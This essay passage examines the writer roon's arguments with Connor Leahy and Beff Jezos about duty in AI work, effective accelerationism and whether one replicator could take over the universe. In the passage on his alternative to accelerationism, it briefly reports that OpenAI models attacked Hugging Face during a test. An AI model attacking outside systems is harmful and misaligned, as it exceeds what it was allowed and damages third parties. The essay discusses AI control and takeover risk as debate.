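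Leahy answered in a much longer letter, which drew about 450,000 views. He used mystical language and told readers to replace words such as "spirits" and "spells" with "memetics" and "speech". In his story, a shaman leaves a valley for the underworld to gain the strength to protect the people at home. Many travellers get stuck there, enjoying their new powers or their relief from fear. Those who finish the journey discover that there were no spirits, only mechanisms that a person can understand and change. Leahy thought roon had got stuck, and compared roon's idea of duty to "I was just following orders".

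Leahy's strongest objection does not depend on the mythology. He argued that a morality of following one's duty can justify anything, "depending on what 'duty' you pick". Calling something you already want to do a duty gives no reason to think it is good. He added that anyone gleefully working on the greatest danger to humanity should suspect that they have chosen badly.

Other parts of the letter are weaker. Leahy treated roon's optimism, his early start in the work and his readiness to be reassured by managers as signs that a destructive culture had captured him. But someone with competent managers and sound reasons for optimism would show the same signs. Another poster, Christian Keil, pointed out that Leahy had explored why roon's worldview would be bad if it were wrong, without showing that it was wrong. Both roon and Leahy agreed, and Leahy said he had aimed at the "defense mechanism"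 and had argued the facts about AI elsewhere.

roon's first response to the letter had been "He kinda cooked my ass." His considered reply of 7 March was that people cannot act well if they reopen every decision. Leahy must have weighed other options before starting Conjecture, but he did not then spend every minute wondering whether to do something else. People who choose a partner don't reconsider whenever somebody attractive walks past. Since nobody can calculate all futures, roon argued, persistent action requires faith, and this is why the greatest startups look like cults. (So do plenty of startups that fail.)

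Roon denied that duty meant taking orders, though he thought it could be honourable to let a braver and more far-sighted person define one's duty. In his view, Arjuna must fight because it is right, and J. Robert Oppenheimer had to build the atomic bomb for the United States, despite the risk of igniting the atmosphere or creating a violent world, because an indecisive Oppenheimer would have "ceded the bomb to the Germans".

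This explains why a person should stick to a duty, but Leahy had asked how to choose one, and both examples take that choice for granted. In the epic that contains the Gita, the warrior Bhishma fights against Arjuna out of loyalty to a vow, although he knows Arjuna's cause is just. A German physicist could likewise have thought it his duty to build the bomb first.

Mowshowitz doubted both examples. He had not read the Gita, but the passages he looked up seemed to combine four arguments for killing one's friends: Krishna commands it, the soul is indestructible, the other side started it, and the war must end. He also understood that Germany had never come very close to building an atomic bomb. The history suggests a further difficulty for roon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He was as committed as his colleagues until he learned that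 Germany had given up the effort, and he left in late 1944. The physicists also dealt with the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere by calculating whether it could.

Mowshowitz agreed with roon that nobody can constantly re-argue whether to pursue a great project. But he thought people should reconsider when circumstances change or they learn something important, and that some projects call for this more often than others. He put marriage near one extreme, where people should stay committed almost no matter what, and building AGI at the other. The difference makes sense because constant doubt can damage a marriage, while a laboratory that periodically reconsiders whether to continue loses some time but might avoid a disaster that affects everybody.

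When Shapira raised the exchange in late 2024, roon did not fully endorse what he had written. He explained that by duty he had meant putting anxiety aside once in a while and using one's greatest technical skill without fear of the outcome. Nobody knows in advance whether an ambitious research project will work, he said, and a researcher who worries about that all the time may never give it a proper try. This is good advice about fear of failure, but doomers fear what will happen if the project succeeds, and a researcher who stops worrying about failure still has to consider that.

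Roon called his apparent surrender to Leahy theatrical, since he thought they had both made great points. Asked in the interview whether he had seen his life in terms of duty around 2021, he said, "Absolutely not," and that he was just having fun. This doesn't quite contradict what he told Leahy, since much of the fun was on Twitter, but he had made his lifelong mission sound more settled than it was.

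### Why risk advocates both attack and value him

Mowshowitz called roon one of the few candidates for a "Worthy Opponent" on AI risk, because roon thinks, prefers good outcomes to bad ones and addresses the actual questions. Shapira praised him for being "very reasonable" and acknowledging the assumptions his optimism depends on. Labenz also appreciated his sincerity, but thought he reflected a wider culture of brilliant young researchers who had adopted the "low anxiety process over outcomes worldview" of elite competitors. That attitude is riskier in AI research than in tennis, where losing harms nobody else.

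Leahy's "grim warning" and Mowshowitz's praise both respond to roon's candour. roon accepted that AI was dangerous, worked at the company risk advocates feared most, and wrote that even its leader could not stop what was coming. This made him more useful to them than someone who denied the danger. Bilge and Leahy treated his statements as evidence that the public should intervene. His candour also made him seem worth persuading. Leahy told him that hundreds of thousands of people followed and listened to him, and that he had written his letter hoping roon would "snap out of it". Mowshowitz thought roon could perhaps slow AGI down himself, "if he put his mind to it".

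## Why roon rejects effective accelerationism

roon agrees with accelerationists about a great deal. Technological progress has long been his test of a good policy, and he told Shapira on The Cognitive Revolution that his talk of duty came from a basic feeling that "AI progress is good". When Shapira asked about dangers other than AI, roon thought it unlikely that nuclear war would end civilisation for good, and brought up falling birth rates. Economic growth depends on more people and better technology, he said, and if either stalls, a modern economy may go into a decline that ends in some kind of dark age.

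He had put this more strongly in a 2023 post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #27*. He wrote that humanity needs an AGI it can coexist with and almost unlimited energy, or it is heading for "civilizational stagnation". From someone who builds AI at OpenAI, this sounds like e/acc, and some of his readers took it that way. A poster called Neirenoir joked that roon "turning out to be an undercover AI safetyist" was the biggest "rugpull" in the history of their corner of Twitter. (A rug pull is a crypto scam in which the promoters run off with the money.) roon replied that these were "the most idiotic party lines to draw".

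Enthusiasm for technology is a poor way to tell the camps apart. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023), Mowshowitz wrote that the people accelerationists call "decels" are mostly among the 5% of people most in favor of technology. He also thought that anyone who asks whether you are an accelerationist or a doomer is very probably an accelerationist, because other people would ask a better question. If those are the only two choices, someone who builds AI for a living and enjoys it will usually be counted as an accelerationist.

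### "There is no thermodynamic god"

roon's 2023 post is also his fullest case against the movement. He wrote that accelerationists "don't believe in AGI". They either don't expect it or reject the concept, so they make no plans for it, and he called this a form of "techno pessimism". He thought self-improving agents might be only a few years away. Anyone who believes that, he argued, will see a technology that could alter the species and will want to avoid mistakes that nobody can reverse.

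His alternative was still to build AI rapidly, while also improving the means of understanding and controlling it. He compared AI to digital life in a laboratory and said that nobody should let it leak without first understanding it. His warning was relevant to his own employer in July 2026, when its models attacked Hugging Face during a test.

roon's explanation for accelerationists who see no risk of extinction was that they doubt machines more capable than people are coming. Mowshowitz considered this the charitable reading. In his view, the only alternatives were that they were lying or thought such machines were somehow entirely safe. roon's explanation may well fit people who adopted the e/acc label because they like startups and dislike regulation, but it doesn't fit Beff Jezos, who predicts in his notes that non-biological minds will spread to the stars.

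Jezos's critics disagree about what he believes. Mowshowitz wrote that Jezos supports actions he expects would probably kill everyone, and considers that outcome good, but added that only about 15% of people with e/acc in their profiles endorse such a position in surveys. Several readers objected that Mowshowitz had not engaged with Jezos's manifesto. One passed on a friend's argument that e/acc is a kind of "alignment by default". In this view, accelerationists trust markets to keep AI beneficial and don't expect it to exterminate people, since that would destroy so much value.

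roon believes in a version of alignment by default too, but his version depends on how developers train the models. The market version needs people to remain worth keeping. Horses were very valuable to the American economy in 1915, and their number then fell from more than 20 million to roughly three million by 1960, as tractors and cars took over their work. People have an advantage that horses lacked, because they own the property and make the laws, but that protects them only while they keep control of both.

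In the last part of his post, roon turns to the physics and writes that "there is no thermodynamic god or guarantee of success". He argued that there is only one state of perfect entropy but an unlimited number of ordered patterns that could copy themselves, so people must "actively choose one that matters to humanity". A year later, Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), an interview with the man behind the Jezos account, included a chapter headed "Building a conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us?"

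This objection addresses the weakest point in the e/acc doctrine. Thermodynamics alone gives no reason to prefer a rainforest to a planet covered in data centres that run nothing anyone would value, since both would capture and use a great deal of energy.

### The strongest replicator

roon's plainest rejection of the movement came in early 2024, during his argument with Connor Leahy. Leahy had called e/acc the "most cartoonish example" of a habit he saw all over San Francisco. It borrows the look of power, he wrote, while it preaches submission to a higher force. roon answered, in the exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz preserved, that he was not "e/acc" and was "repelled by the idea of letting the strongest replicator win".

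A replicator is any pattern that makes copies of itself, such as a gene, a chain letter or a computer virus. The patterns that copy best become the most common, whether or not they are good for anyone. roon's link between e/acc and replicators has a basis in e/acc's own principles. A reader commenting on Jezos's newsletter quoted the principle that matter rearranges itself to serve the "preservation and replication of its unique phase of matter", and pointed out that it emphasizes replication rather than usefulness.

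Leahy then used the word against roon, whose sense of duty he suspected of serving "The Great Deceiver/Replicator". He had a point. If competition between laboratories selects for the strongest replicator, an employee who hates that outcome may contribute to it as much as one who welcomes it. roon's disavowal indicates his aims, but whether his work serves them depends on whether control research advances alongside capabilities, as he wanted.

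By 2026 he was using religious language for the same fear. Mowshowitz's *What is Anthropic?* (2026) quotes a post in which roon described OpenAI's rival Anthropic as an organisation that "loves and worships" its model, Claude. He guessed that Claude would come to screen job applicants and help write performance reviews, and so start to select the people who build it. He said he respected this and was even somewhat in awe of it, but had written the post as a caution about a "single point of failure". He wrote that he wanted "the human pantheon rather than machine god".

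Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, denied that his examples showed worship, and roon conceded that he had "quite a low bar" for the word. Another Anthropic employee said that Claude does not run the company and that monasteries don't employ people to catch their god lying. But Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, found the description fairly accurate and the relationship "pretty scary", and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed. roon works for a competitor, so the example suits his interests, but the worry applies to any laboratory that gives its model a say in hiring.

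### The exchange with Jezos

In July 2026, roon asked Jezos on X whether e/acc could end anywhere but in a "machine god". Jezos answered that physics disfavours a singleton, a single system that ends up controlling everything that matters. roon replied that one better replicator could take over more than 99% of the reachable universe. Jezos answered that diversity is more robust in changing environments.

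They were partly talking about different things. Jezos has a reasonable case that a singleton would find it hard to govern on a cosmic scale, because a message takes years to travel even between neighbouring stars. But a replicator only has to spread, and it can do that without central control. One variety of wheat can cover most of a country's farmland without any plant controlling the others. Jezos and roon could therefore both be right, with copies of a single pattern filling the universe and no single mind ruling it.

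How likely that is depends on how long one pattern keeps its advantage. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a new pattern starts with one millionth of the available resources and grows 1% faster than everything else in each generation. If p is its share after t generations, then

p / (1 − p) ≈ 0.000001 × 1.01^t.

The pattern passes 99% when the left side reaches 99, which takes ln(99,000,000) / ln(1.01), or about 1,850 generations. Its share stays below 1% for half of that time, so an observer might dismiss it. It reaches 50% after about 1,390 generations and 99% about 460 generations later. With a 10% advantage, this takes about 193 generations in total. Software that copies itself in minutes could get there in less than a day, although in practice it would soon run short of computers.

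Jezos disputes the assumption that the environment stays the same. Suppose conditions reverse every 100 generations, so that the pattern grows 1% faster than its rivals, then 1% slower. It becomes about 2.7 times as common relative to them in each good period, then loses that gain in the next bad one, so it never exceeds about three parts in a million. In this case Jezos is right, and the better replicator never takes over, because no pattern stays better for long enough.

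But the reversals have to balance for diversity to last. If conditions favour the pattern for 60 generations in every 100 and its rivals for the other 40, the pattern still wins, though it takes about 9,250 generations to pass 99%. Even when good and bad spells are equally likely, a long run of luck can bring one pattern close to total dominance. Diversity is much safer when being rare is an advantage. For instance, diseases often spread most easily through the most common type of host, which favours rarer types. Jezos would need to show that rarity gives advanced AI systems a similar advantage, and the fact that environments change doesn't establish that.

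Jezos's favourite theorem, Fisher's, also creates a problem for his argument. He objects to regulation because it suppresses the variance that drives gains in fitness under the theorem, but selection also uses up that variance. In the illustration, variance peaks when the new pattern has half of the resources and has fallen by 96% by the time it has 99%. In a stable environment, competition therefore destroys the diversity that Jezos values unless something else keeps supplying new variety.

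Diversity can also lose out even when it is better for the whole system. In the early nineteenth century, a single potato variety, the Lumper, spread across much of Ireland because it grew so well on poor land. It had little resistance to blight, but this didn't slow its spread because the blight didn't arrive until 1845. About a million people died in the famine that followed. Jezos can cite this as proof that monocultures are fragile, but that is little comfort to the people who have to live through such a collapse.

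An intelligent replicator might not fail as the potato did. It could foresee a change in conditions and modify itself, or keep different designs for different environments. The result would be varied and robust but still one lineage with one set of goals.

### Would the diversity include people?

Even if Jezos is right that many patterns will survive and none will ever take more than a small share, his argument gives no reason to expect that humans will be among the survivors. A universe with a million kinds of machine and no human beings would still be diverse.

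If survival depends on how fast something can copy itself, humans are unlikely to do well. They take about 20 years to mature, and in many countries birth rates, whose decline worries roon, have fallen below replacement. An AI system can copy itself as fast as it can find hardware. Humans might survive in places where machines gain little by competing with them, or because the machines' goals include human survival. Alignment research deals with what goals machines have, and Jezos hoped competition would make that research unnecessary.

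Jezos could reply that this objection assumes an attachment to the human form, which he rejects. A future full of conscious minds might satisfy him whatever they were made of. He would be consistent, but he would also be conceding roon's point about where e/acc may lead. roon wants a pattern chosen because it matters to humanity, and he won't accept one merely because it survived.

His own position has a difficulty. If a slightly faster replicator can take over nearly everything, somebody has to stop it from copying itself, everywhere and for a very long time. An authority strong enough to do that starts to resemble the machine god he fears. A pantheon would have to do it by agreement, and every member would need to be able to detect cheating, with the others strong enough to stop the cheater. The international tools for pacing AI that roon has since asked for would be an early step towards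 this, but nobody has built them yet.

Jezos dislikes concentrated power too. Reason says its interview with him is about AI that stays beyond the control of any single corporation or government, and asks in the title whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". Both men want many centres of power, but Jezos expects open competition to preserve them, while roon thinks it could just as easily produce one winner.

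### The OpenAI crisis and accelerationists' view of roon

The difference became practical in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. The next day Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!" (Lichtenberg, 2023, *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*). Andreessen also reposted a thread in which another founder told "doomer people" that they had made their attempt with a "ridiculous stunt". Jezos replied to that founder that infiltration had always been the doomers' plan, and advised companies to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined".

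At that point nobody outside the company knew exactly why the board had acted. Andreessen and Jezos treated the dismissal as a defeat for everyone who worried about AI. roon, by his own later account, kept the dismissal separate from those worries and reminded people that alignment research was still vital. His original posts are harder to trace than Andreessen's, so their tone and exact timing are uncertain. His advice went against the mood at the time. Mowshowitz complained in *AI #40* (2023) that accelerationists had spent those weeks equating anyone who feared smarter-than-human AI with terrorists and cultists.

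roon also made fun of the movement's sense of grievance. Mowshowitz credits him with the observation that e/acc has a persecution complex, though he gives only the gist of the remark. In the same article he proposed roon as a moderator for a debate between Jezos and Leahy, with Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as another good choice. Mowshowitz evidently thought that both sides might accept roon as fair, but this was a risk advocate's opinion.

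Accelerationists' opinion of roon is much harder to establish. Andreessen used roon's slang before e/acc existed, but neither he nor Jezos has publicly given a considered opinion of roon's views about AI. Neirenoir, who joked about the "undercover AI safetyist", is an ordinary poster whose own allegiance is unclear.

Effective accelerationists did not treat everyone who acknowledged existential risk as an enemy. In late 2023 Buterin acknowledged it and proposed "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised or differential. He still won strong endorsements from the e/acc crowd, which Mowshowitz attributed to his credibility and his command of their language. roon has similar advantages. Jezos refused to debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 and accused him of crypto grift, but he answered roon's challenge in 2026 with an argument.
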